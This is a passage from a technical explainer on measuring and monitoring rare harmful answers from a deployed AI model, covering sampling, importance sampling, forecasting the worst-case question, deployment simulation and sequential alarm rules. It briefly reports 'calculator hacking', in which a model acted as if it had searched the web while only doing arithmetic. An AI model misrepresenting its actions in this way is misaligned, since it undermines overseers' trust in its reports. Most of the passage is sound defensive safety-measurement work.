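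The correction depends on the classifier's sensitivity, which is hard to measure because nobody sees the cases it misses. Reading unflagged conversations is a very weak check. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and find no harm, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 300 missed cases per million, compared with the 9 found among flagged conversations.

The developer can instead run the classifier on conversations already known to be harmful. If it flags 90 out of 100, its sensitivity is probably between 83% and 94%, which puts the corrected count between 9.5 and 10.9 a day. This range doesn't allow for chance variation in the uncorrected count of 9. It is fairly narrow, but the known cases may be unusually easy to detect, since somebody has already found them.

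Cases from another source, such as doctors' reports, give a fairer test of the classifier's sensitivity. Suppose doctors' reports lead reviewers to 20 genuine cases in a month, and the classifier had flagged only 12 of them. That suggests a sensitivity of about 60%, so the 270 cases found through flags that month would imply a total of about 450 instead of 300. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, and cases that doctors notice may be unusual too, but the developer should at least stop trusting the 90% figure.

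In a system that keeps learning, the classifier's sensitivity can also change even if nobody changes the classifier. It may miss more cases if later checkpoints only hint at the advice. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% while the harm rises from 10 to 15 cases a day, reviewers will find 15 × 0.6 = 9 cases a day, the same number as before.

The developer therefore has to re-estimate the error rates with new answers from the current checkpoint. If the assistant gives a bad answer in 1% of conversations about stopping a medicine, doctors would have to label 10,000 new answers on that subject to collect 100 bad ones. That is too much work to repeat for every daily update, but it is feasible every month or two, or whenever the assistant's style visibly changes.

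### Spreading the reading by score

Stratified sampling is a compromise between reading only flagged conversations, which makes the estimate depend entirely on the classifier, and reading at random, which wastes nearly all the effort. Reviewers read some conversations from every group, but far more from the groups likely to contain the harm. For example, the invented assistant's developer could divide 10,000 readings a day as follows, with invented numbers of cases in each group.

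| Classifier score | Conversations | Expected cases | Read by reviewers | Each case found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 1,009 | 9 | 1,009 | 1 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 0.9 | 2,700 | 7.4 |
| Low | 978,991 | 0.1 | 6,291 | 156 |

If N is the size of a group, n the number read and k the number of cases found, the estimated total is

Σ (N/n) · k.

Reviewers read about one in 156 of the low-scoring conversations, so each case they find there counts as about 156 in the estimate. Once they have read the whole top group, the estimate is most precise if they divide the remaining reading among the other groups in proportion to √(N × expected cases), where N is the number of conversations in a group. The low-scoring group gets the most reading because it is so large, even though it contains almost no cases.

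The typical error of the daily estimate falls from 32 cases with purely random reading to about 6. The error of a 30-day average falls from about 6 to 1, which is small enough to detect a rise from 10 to 15 cases a day. Matching this accuracy with random reading would require reading about 320,000 conversations a day.

This estimate also stays right on average if the classifier gets worse. If harmful conversations start to get lower scores, reviewers find fewer of them among the high scores and more among the lower ones. Weighting the cases corrects for this, though the estimate becomes noisier. The drawback is that each case found in the low-scoring group has a weight of 156. Such a case should turn up only about once in four years, but a single one would add 5 a day to that month's average and look exactly like the rise in the example.

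The plan above still needs 42 full-time reviewers, so a developer would probably have an AI model do most of the reading. OpenAI's method for finding the conversations most worth evaluating, LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), combines a reasoning model with logistic classifiers, which take less compute to run. These classifiers are simple formulas that turn a list of numbers into a probability. Judging by the name, the reasoning model's verdicts train the classifiers, whose scores then determine the next batch, and the process repeats. Conversations chosen this way don't represent all conversations, so to estimate a rate from them, the developer has to record each one's chance of selection and weight it as in the table.

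### Importance sampling

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a developer can measure h(x), the chance of a harmful answer to question x, without any users by asking the model the same question many times. A single try can be misleading, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model trained to refuse harmful requests, complied with 1.6% of 313 such requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

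Ten thousand answers per question is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, in which they take answers from a deliberately less safe model and correct for having done so. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the real model gives answer y, let q(y|x) be the same for the unsafe model, and let H(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

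h(x) = Σ p(y|x) · H(y) = Σ q(y|x) · [p(y|x)/q(y|x)] · H(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the unsafe model's answers, so k of those answers give the estimate

h(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ [p(yᵢ|x)/q(yᵢ|x)] · H(yᵢ).

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe model gives the same answer once in 5. Each harmful answer from the unsafe model then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the real model's rate. The real model would probably have produced no harmful answers in 500 tries.

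The method fails if the unsafe model cannot give a harmful answer that the real model can. Its estimates also become very noisy if the two models differ too much. Angell and colleagues make the unsafe model by activation steering. They subtract the real model's average internal activity on safe examples from its average on unsafe ones, and add the result to the model's activity as it writes. To keep the two models close, they can blend the models' word probabilities, or let the unsafe model write only the beginning of an answer and the real one finish it. They choose the settings by testing them on a tenth of the requests.

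Across five small open models, the estimates for most requests agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report a larger reduction for the open model Qwen 3 4B, using a version of it with less safety training as the unsafe model. Labs usually already have such versions.

Ordinary sampling is enough for the harm in the invented example. At a failure rate of 1%, 1,000 answers about stopping a medicine should contain about 10 bad ones. Importance sampling becomes worthwhile for the most dangerous cases, such as stopping insulin, where the chance of a bad answer might be one in 100,000. The developer also needs to try many wordings, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

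### When the estimate is wrong and looks precise

*PosteriorBench*, by Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), gives some reason for caution about unsafe stand-ins. They sampled a billion responses from a small open model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, to learn what its rare responses look like. They then tested ways of producing such responses with less computation, including steering, on 21 tasks with probabilities from about one in 10 to one in 100,000. No method both used little computation and matched the real distribution closely. The methods that used the least computation stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on genuine rare responses did better with enough computing power, but it requires collecting those responses, which developers hope to avoid.

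If the unsafe model's harmful answers differ from the assistant's, the estimate tends to be too low. For example, if half of the assistant's harmful answers are blunt and half are hints, but the unsafe model is nearly always blunt, most runs will return about half of the true rate. Very occasionally, the unsafe model will produce a hint, which gets an enormous weight. These rare runs make the estimate right on average, but a developer who runs the test once will probably see a low number with a misleadingly small margin of error. Xun and colleagues scored how closely the responses matched the real ones, not the resulting probability estimates, so their results don't contradict the agreement that Angell and colleagues found. Most of the tasks Xun and colleagues used were also artificially simple, such as producing a swear word or a Chinese character.

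Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the real model instead of an unsafe one. The model starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, software groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm, copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each group's total weight stays the same, so if an answer with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each has a weight of 0.001. The final weights of the harmful answers add up to an estimate that is right on average even if the grouping is poor, though poor grouping makes it noisier. If doctors later revise the definition of the harm, the developer can also reuse the same answers, whereas an unsafe model built for the old definition may no longer be suitable.

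An estimate of exactly zero deserves particular suspicion. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the event and returned zero, while another method tended to overestimate. They argue that the choice should depend on which error would do more harm. For medical advice, a developer should probably prefer the method that overestimates. Their models had at most four layers and the event was a single word, so the ranking may not hold for a large assistant. Still, the rule of three doesn't apply to a zero from a failed search, which isn't comparable to 300,000 clean conversations.

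### Forecasting the worst question

Some questions are much more likely than others to draw a harmful answer, and a large deployment will include worse ones than any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst will be. They measure the chance p of a harmful answer for each test question and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

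Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones. Along the line, −log p for the worst question shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

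For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. −log p has then fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in questions, the chance for the worst question is 4.6% among 10,000, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million. A developer could therefore test 1,000 questions, find none with more than a 1% chance of a harmful answer, and still expect a million questions from users to include one that produces a harmful answer about a quarter of the time.

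Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, with deployments of up to 90,000 questions. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst case. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether a disaster is likely, but they are much too coarse to detect a 50% increase. Most of the measurements used the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but covers only some of the ways to do harm.

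The forecast assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same source. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues use a separate language model to help generate artificial prompts, then estimate how often a tested model rambles or repeats itself, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. Their estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts. They say the figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often users will see the behavior.

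### Replaying recent conversations through a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses real conversations as the source. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Choose random points in recent conversations, keep everything up to the user's message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
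3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader and count each kind of misbehavior. The share found is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and publish how good the forecast was.

They tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, covering 20 kinds of misbehavior. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Where a rate changed by at least half and a comparison was possible, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right.

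However, Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate stays the same, and it wasn't. Many rates hardly changed, so assuming no change was hard to improve on. Among the 11 rates that changed by at least half, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption for 8. This is useful because developers mainly want to know about changes, but 8 out of 11 is not much evidence.

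The largest error was for a behavior the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that if the simulated software had matched the real software perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

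Replayed conversations don't look like tests. When asked, a model classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the examples from each traditional test. People outside OpenAI can run a rougher version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

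The invented assistant's harm is too rare for this method as it stands. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new misbehavior only at rates of about 30 per million or more, and the higher rate in the example is half that. They also smooth their counts by replacing K cases in N replies with (K + ½)/(N + 1), so that a zero doesn't break the comparisons. No cases in 300,000 replies then becomes 1.7 per million. That is a reasonable best guess, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be anything up to 10 per million. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for rare harms but haven't tried it.

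### Fixed models and fixed users

All of these methods take a measurement at one time and apply it to another, so each assumes that something stays the same.

| Method | What it assumes about the model | What it assumes about users |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Nothing, if the result describes only the period sampled | Nothing, with the same condition |
| Classifier and review | Harmful answers are as easy to recognize as when someone last measured sensitivity | Their requests don't make harmful answers easier or harder to recognize |
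| Stratified sample | Only that scores still separate the groups well enough to save effort | The same |
| Importance sampling | The checkpoint tested is the one in use | They ask the tested questions; how often must come from other data |
| Extreme value forecast | The same | Future questions come from the same mix as the test |
| Deployment Simulation | The new model doesn't change after the test | They ask what they asked recently and react to the new model as to the old |

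Random sampling requires the fewest assumptions, but daily retraining makes the result harder to interpret. If the harm rate stays at 10 per million for 25 days and then jumps to 40 for 5 days, the monthly average is 15, a rate that no checkpoint had. Estimating the rate over shorter periods would show the jump, but each period would contain fewer cases, and checking every day raises the risk of false alarms.

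The methods that test a single checkpoint have to be rerun from scratch after every update. Importance sampling avoids some of this work, because the developer can keep yesterday's answers from the unsafe model and recompute only how likely today's checkpoint is to give them. This takes much less computation than generating new answers, but it will tend to miss a harmful phrasing that none of the saved answers contains. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on a system that retrains daily.

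Freezing the model wouldn't keep the rates constant. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehavior often varied more within a single GPT-5 release than between one release and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. A forecast based on last month's conversations can therefore be out of date before the next release.

### Injuries that appear late

Everything so far counts bad advice, which is not the same as injury. With invented figures, if 30% of the people who get the harmful advice follow it and 2% of those come to serious harm, the baseline rate leads to

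10 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.06

injuries a day, or about 22 a year. These are what the developer most wants to prevent, but they come to light slowly. Suppose that a fifth become known within a month. One known injury from last month's conversations would then suggest about five in total, and with a count that small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one to almost 30. The one-fifth also has to come from earlier injuries, and a news story that prompts people to report sooner will make it wrong.

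Most of the injuries may be known after a year, but by then the hypothetical assistant has been updated 365 times, and the developer has only learned how dangerous an old checkpoint was. It therefore makes sense to count instances of harmful advice for day-to-day monitoring, and to use the injuries to check whether reviewers have assigned each medicine the right severity level.

### Outcomes that the advice itself hides

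The assistant's answer also affects which outcomes get recorded. A user who is told "see your doctor first" may well go, and the doctor will notice a problem, but a user who is told "you can stop" has no reason to go. Medical records will therefore contain more about people who got good advice than about those who got bad advice.

The benefit of good advice can also be hard to see. If a user keeps taking the tablets because of a warning and stays healthy, nothing in the data shows that the warning prevented a stroke. Let Y₁ be a person's outcome after bad advice to stop and Y₀ the outcome after advice to continue. The harm caused by the bad advice is the average of Y₁ − Y₀, but only one of these outcomes occurs for each person.

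Comparing injury rates between users who got the bad advice and users who didn't can be misleading, because the assistant may give the advice mostly to users who feel well and push for it. Suppose 3% of these users are injured after stopping treatment, but only 1% would have been injured if they had continued. Suppose also that the assistant sends sicker users to a doctor, and 4% of them are injured anyway. The bad advice then looks safer in the raw data, at 3% against 4%, even though it tripled the risk for those who got it.

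It would be unethical to solve this by randomly assigning people good or bad advice. The developer could instead ask everyone who discusses stopping a medicine, whatever answer they get, for permission to contact them a few months later. If a tenth of the 1,000 people a day agree, the developer would follow up about 365 people a year who got the harmful advice. It would also need to ask for a relative's or doctor's contact details, because the people worst affected may be unable to reply.

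## Setting alarm thresholds for continuous monitoring

The developer of the hypothetical assistant can now track how many harmful answers its classifier and reviewers confirm each day. On average, they find about nine out of ten. If the rate of harmful answers rises to 15 per million and they still catch 90% of them, they will confirm an average of 13.5 a day.

Daily counts vary a lot around these averages. Counts of rare, separate events usually follow a Poisson distribution. If the average is m cases a day, the probability of exactly x cases in a day is e^(−m) × m^x / x!. The chance of exactly 13 cases in a day is 5% before the rise and 11% after it, so one such day is weak evidence that the rate has risen. The developer needs a rule for deciding when the counts justify an alarm.

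### Why a test repeated every day must raise a false alarm

In an ordinary significance test, an analyst calculates the chance of seeing a count at least as high as the observed one if nothing had changed, and treats a chance below 5% as evidence of a change. At the baseline rate, the hypothetical assistant has a 4.1% chance of producing 15 or more confirmed cases in a day, so the cutoff would be 15.

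That is reasonable for a single test planned in advance. If the developer repeats it every day, the chance of getting through n days without a false alarm is (1 − 0.041)ⁿ, which is 28% after a month and about 1 in 5 million after a year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls this a fundamental trap for people who monitor models. A stricter cutoff only postpones the false alarm, because any fixed daily chance above zero makes one nearly certain if monitoring continues long enough.

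The developer therefore has to decide how often it can tolerate false alarms. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) measures this with the average run length, which is the average time until an alarm when nothing has changed. The false alarm rate is 1 divided by that time. The detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. For a rule that looks at each day separately, the average run length in days is 1 divided by the daily chance of an alarm before the change, and the average delay is 1 divided by the daily chance after it.

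| Alarm at this many cases in a day | False alarm chance per day | Average time between false alarms | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.1% | 24 days | 2.7 days |
| 17 | 1.1% | 90 days | 4.9 days |
| 19 | 0.24% | 412 days | 10.9 days |
| 22 | 0.017% | 16 years | 49 days |

The first rule in the invented example raises an alarm when the daily count is 19 or more. False alarms are rare, at one every 412 days, but after the rise the count stays below 19 on 91% of days, so the average delay is 11 days. About five more people get harmful advice each day, or about 55 over that delay. Lowering the cutoff to 15 would cut the delay to under three days, but staff would then investigate 15 false alarms a year and might stop taking alarms seriously.

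### Adding up small excesses

Rule one ignores everything that happened before today. A run of 14, 15, 13 and 16 cases is much stronger evidence of a rise than any of those days alone, but it would not trigger an alarm. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − k),

where x is today's count and k is the reference value. Rule two sets k to 4.5/ln 1.5, or about 11.1. A count of x is e^(−4.5) × 1.5^x times as likely if the average is 13.5 as it is if the average is 9, and this ratio equals 1 when x is 11.1. Higher counts are evidence for a rise and push the total up.

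At baseline the total falls by an average of 2.1 a day and keeps returning to zero. After the rise it grows by an average of 2.4 a day. If the developer sets the alarm threshold at 11, false alarms come about every 500 days and the average delay is just over five days. That is half the delay of rule one, with slightly fewer false alarms. Shin and colleagues note that when both distributions are known, no other rule with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM, but the developer doesn't really know either distribution.

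### Multiplying the evidence

Rule three uses the same ratio but multiplies it from day to day, starting from 1:

M(today) = M(yesterday) × e^(−4.5) × 1.5^x.

It alarms when M reaches 100. M is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the developer can check at any moment without inflating the chance of a false alarm. Here are all three rules in the first five days after the rise, with invented counts:

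| Day | Confirmed cases | Rule one | CUSUM total | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | No alarm | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 16 | No alarm | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 11 | No alarm | 5.7 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 15 | No alarm | 9.6 | 49 |
| 5 | 14 | No alarm | 12.5, alarm | 159, alarm |

It helps to think of M as the winnings of someone who starts with one dollar and bets every day that the harm has risen. If the average is still 9, the expected value of each day's factor is

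e^(−4.5) × e^(9 × (1.5 − 1)) = 1,

so the game is fair, and no way of choosing when to stop makes the expected winnings more than a dollar. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100 dollars. If the chance of ever getting there were above 1%, the expected winnings would be above a dollar, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance that rule three ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however many years the developer keeps checking. Farran calls this result Ville's inequality. In general, an alarm at 1/α keeps the lifetime chance below α.

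After the rise, the logarithm of M grows by 0.97 a day on average. It must grow by 4.6 for M to reach 100, which suggests about five days. The true average is nearer six, because the developer checks M only once a day and it usually overshoots 100.

### When the rise comes late

The estimate of five or six days assumes that rule three starts on the day of the rise. Before the rise, the logarithm of M falls by 0.85 a day on average. If the rule starts 30 days earlier, M is around one hundred-billionth by the time of the rise, and the average delay grows to about 32 days. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) derive a worst-case delay for their monitor that also grows with the time before the change.

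The solution is to start a new e-process every day and keep the old ones running. Farran gives the process that starts on day t a share 1/(t(t + 1)) of the original dollar. These shares add up to 1, so the combined bet is still fair and the 1% lifetime limit still holds. But processes that start later get smaller stakes. A process that starts on day 100 has to multiply its stake by about a million to reach 100 dollars, which takes about 15 days after the rise. One that starts on day 1,000 would take about 20 days.

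The developer can instead start every new process at a value of 1, then either sum the values of all the processes or use only the largest. *E-detectors* covers both methods, which *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) calls the e-Shiryaev–Roberts and e-CUSUM detectors, respectively. Neither limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Setting the alarm threshold at 1/α guarantees only that false alarms are at least 1/α days apart on average.

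Keeping the best process is rule two in different units, since a CUSUM total of 11 corresponds to evidence of 1.5^11, or about 86. The general theorem guarantees at least 86 days between false alarms, while the real figure for Poisson counts is about 500. The guaranteed figure is lower because the theorem also covers cases where nobody knows the exact distribution. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), these were the first methods with a provable average run length for many such problems.

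For a routine alarm that sends staff to investigate, rule two seems better. A false alarm every year or so is worth accepting for a five-day delay that doesn't grow over time. The lifetime limit makes more sense for an alarm that automatically shuts the assistant down.

### A baseline that is slightly wrong

All these figures assume that the baseline is exactly 9 confirmed cases a day. Four weeks of baseline data would contain about 252 confirmed cases. With that many, the estimated daily average would have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 1.1 cases from chance alone, so the true average could easily be 10.

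| Rule | If the baseline is 9 | If it is really 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One: 19 or more in a day | False alarm every 412 days | Every 139 days |
| Two: CUSUM reaching 11 | About every 500 days | About every 80 days |
| Three: one e-process reaching 100 | At most a 1% chance ever | About a 6% chance |

Rule two is affected most because it adds up the same small error every day. Rule three loses its guarantee because the average daily factor is now e^0.5, or 1.65, instead of 1. If the true baseline were above 11.1, M would tend to grow and a false alarm would be certain. If the true baseline is below 9, all three rules raise fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a 50% rise.

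A weekly pattern causes a similar problem. If more harm occurs at weekends, as in the earlier example, reviewers will confirm about 7.6 cases on each weekday and 12.6 on each weekend day. Rule one then has a 5.5% chance of a false alarm on each weekend day, which means about one false alarm every nine weeks. The developer can fix this by replacing 9 with the expected count m for that day. Rule three's factor becomes e^(−m/2) × 1.5^x, which is again fair.

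The simplest way to allow for an uncertain average is to use the top of its plausible range. If the developer designs rule three to distinguish 13.5 from 10 instead of from 9, the average delay grows from about six days to about ten. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 6%, which is the 5% chance that the baseline is above 10 plus 1% for the e-process.

### The test that vaccine regulators use

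Vaccine safety teams have monitored accumulating data for rare harms for about twenty years, usually with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes it as an extension of Abraham Wald's sequential test. Wald's test requires the analyst to know both the baseline and the size of the rise. Rule three has the same limitation, since the 1.5 in its formula is a guess.

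MaxSPRT replaces the guess with whatever rise fits the data best. If O is the number of cases so far and E the number expected, the statistic is

LLR = O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

when O is above E, and zero otherwise. The five days in the table have 68 cases against an expected 45, so the LLR is 5.07, which corresponds to evidence of 160 to 1. This is almost the same as rule three's 159 because the observed rise happens to be 51%.

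But the analyst can't use rule three's threshold, because choosing the best-fitting rise afterward is no longer a fair bet. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain how to find the right one:

1. Decide how many times to look at the data, and how many cases to expect by each look.
2. Simulate a million histories in which nothing changes.
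3. Record the highest LLR in each history.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the histories exceed.

This treats the 5% as a budget. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that each look at the data uses part of it, according to how much of the expected information has arrived. Monitoring ends when the budget runs out. That suits a vaccination campaign, but an assistant that retrains every day has no natural end date, which is a good reason to prefer rules two and three.

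In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied MaxSPRT to the records of over 43 million people. For each month, they compared cases of selected conditions after vaccination with rates from 2018 and 2019. They found signals for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, by April 30, 2021, and for myocarditis by September 30, both before Korean regulators took safety measures. They found none for heart attacks or for an intestinal condition included because vaccines shouldn't affect it. These results are encouraging, but the researchers did the analysis years later and chose the conditions partly because they already knew which ones regulators had linked to the vaccines.

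### When bias matters more than repeated testing

Schuemie and colleagues checked how often MaxSPRT raises false alarms in practice. They used records of people vaccinated against swine flu in 2009 and 2010, and compared the rates of 93 outcomes after vaccination with rates from the year before. They chose outcomes that the vaccine almost certainly doesn't cause, such as a bruised toe, so any signal for one of them is a false alarm.

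| Method | False alarms (target 5%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests, repeated monthly | 28.0% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% |
| Correction for bias only | 10.8% |
| MaxSPRT and correction for bias | 5.4% |

The correction uses the apparent effects for the harmless outcomes to estimate how far off the comparison tends to be when there is no real effect. The researchers built that spread into the threshold. The correction helped more than MaxSPRT did. When they compared people with themselves at other times instead of with the previous year, all four methods raised false alarms for between 2.2% and 5.4% of outcomes.

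An old baseline may therefore be a bigger problem than repeated testing. The developer of the invented assistant could apply the same rules to measures that updates shouldn't affect, such as how often reviewers flag the frozen reference model's answers to a fixed set of questions. If that rate rises too, the reviewers have probably changed.

Trends can also hide a real difference. The team that built the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links health records to monitor vaccine safety, first tried its method on an old whooping cough vaccine known to cause more fever-related seizures than its replacement. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the old vaccine appeared safer because recorded seizure rates had been rising, most likely as data collection improved.

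A version called the conditional MaxSPRT allows for chance error in the baseline, but not for bias. Silva and Maro (2026) say in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* that it is preferable when the baseline group is less than five times as large as the monitored group. With four weeks of baseline data, the invented assistant would meet that condition on its sixth day.

Silva and Maro focus mainly on a different problem, that cases can change after the test. Diagnoses get revised, just as reviewers sometimes overturn a verdict. Removing one case divides rule three's evidence by 1.5, so if reviewers overturned 2 of the 68 cases in the table, M would fall from 159 to 71 and there would have been no alarm. Silva and Maro set thresholds high enough to allow for a certain number of revisions. For rule three, allowing for two means waiting until M reaches 225.

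### Recent monitors for AI models

Timans and colleagues remove the need to guess the size of the rise. Their monitor multiplies its evidence, after each prediction, by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, ε is the tolerated error rate, and λ is the size of the bet. Rule three is a special case. With ε at 9 per million and λ at 0.5, each confirmed case multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and a million harmless conversations together multiply it by e^(−4.5). But Timans and colleagues adjust λ as data arrive, betting more when recent errors are further above ε.

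The tests used image classifiers and a model of wear in ship turbines, with a tolerated error rate of 10% and a 10% lifetime limit on false alarms. A simple running average of errors reacted quickly but raised too many false alarms. The betting methods stayed within the limit but took longer, and the version above was the fastest of them. The approach looks sound, but a 10% error rate is 10,000 times the baseline rate of the harmful medical advice, and the tests relied on having the right answer after every prediction.

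People can usually label only a few answers. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine those labels with many more from an AI model. Suppose the AI judge marks 6% of a large batch of answers as wrong. On a small batch that people also check, it marks 5% as wrong while people mark 8%. The judge's rate is 3 percentage points too low on the small batch, so adding 3 points to the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 9%. This correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge makes the estimate noisier.

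In the language model test, each step had one answer labeled by people and 15 labeled by AI. The questions became harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a refined version of the method, the alarm came at about step 450. So the AI labels help, but having a good judge matters more than just having one. Even the earliest alarm came about 170 steps after the error rate passed the tolerated level, which is a long delay given the generous 25% overall limit on false alarms.

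A bigger problem for long-running systems is that this method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If the invented assistant's count rises from 9 to 13.5 after 300 quiet days, and the developer tolerates an average of 11, the average won't pass that limit until 240 days after the rise.

Farran's monitor tests for any lasting change in calibration, which is how well a model's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. It needs no baseline period. Farran compared it with seven standard drift detectors on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after.

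| | False alarms before the change | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change that starts in part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farran's monitor | 3.8% of streams | 77 observations | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN, the best standard detector | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |

Four of the other detectors raised false alarms in over 90% of streams. Farran ran them all with default settings, so careful tuning would probably help. ADWIN was better on every measure in this test, but it has no guarantee beyond these 2,500 observations. The slow response to local changes is worrying for rare harms, which nearly always start in a small part of the data. A developer could still use such a monitor on the classifier that produces the daily flags, since a change in its calibration would distort the counts.

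### Which changes deserve an alarm

A monitor that detects any change will also raise an alarm when the system improves. Farran's monitor can't distinguish better calibration from worse, so someone has to look at the data after each alarm. Rules one to three respond only to increases, but they still need a boundary between trivial increases and harmful ones.

Zhang and colleagues set this boundary explicitly, raising an alarm only when the lowest plausible value of the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the highest plausible baseline by more than a chosen tolerance. Jeong and colleagues similarly tested whether the risk exceeded a margin that depended on how severe and how common the condition was. In rule two, the reference value of 11.1 acts as a tolerance even if the developer doesn't intend it to. If the harm settles at 10.5 cases a day, the total still tends to fall, and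 any alarm will be mostly due to chance. A developer who considers 10.5 unacceptable has to choose a lower reference value and accept either more false alarms or a higher threshold.

For medical advice, the tolerance should depend on severity. An extra case a day can wait for the monthly review if it involves hay fever tablets, but not if it involves insulin, so each severity level needs its own count.

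A change in users can also set off an alarm when the model hasn't changed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) addresses this problem in models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, far more people refinance, and the model's predictions are too low for everyone. That calls for a simple adjustment, but a model that no longer ranks borrowers correctly has a more serious problem. Xu's monitor distinguishes the two problems by taking the month's number of early repayments as given, then checking whether the borrowers who repaid were the ones the model had rated as more likely to.

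Xu tested it on 1.3 million US home loans, setting aside 2016 to 2025 for a final check. One model was retrained every January and another stayed frozen. For both, the monitor of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018, while the main monitor of the ranking never did. A more sensitive monitor tracks changes in how strongly scores and repayments are linked. In April 2018 it signaled that the link had weakened for the frozen model, and in August 2019 it signaled that the link had strengthened for the retrained one. Nobody knows when any true changes occurred in these data, so the test shows that the monitors behave differently but not that each alarm was right.

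The same threshold can give very different guarantees about false alarms, as in Xu's design. The main ranking monitor starts once and alarms at 20, so its lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The level monitor also alarms at 20, but it sums many processes, with a new one starting each month, so it is guaranteed only that false alarms are at least 20 months apart on average.

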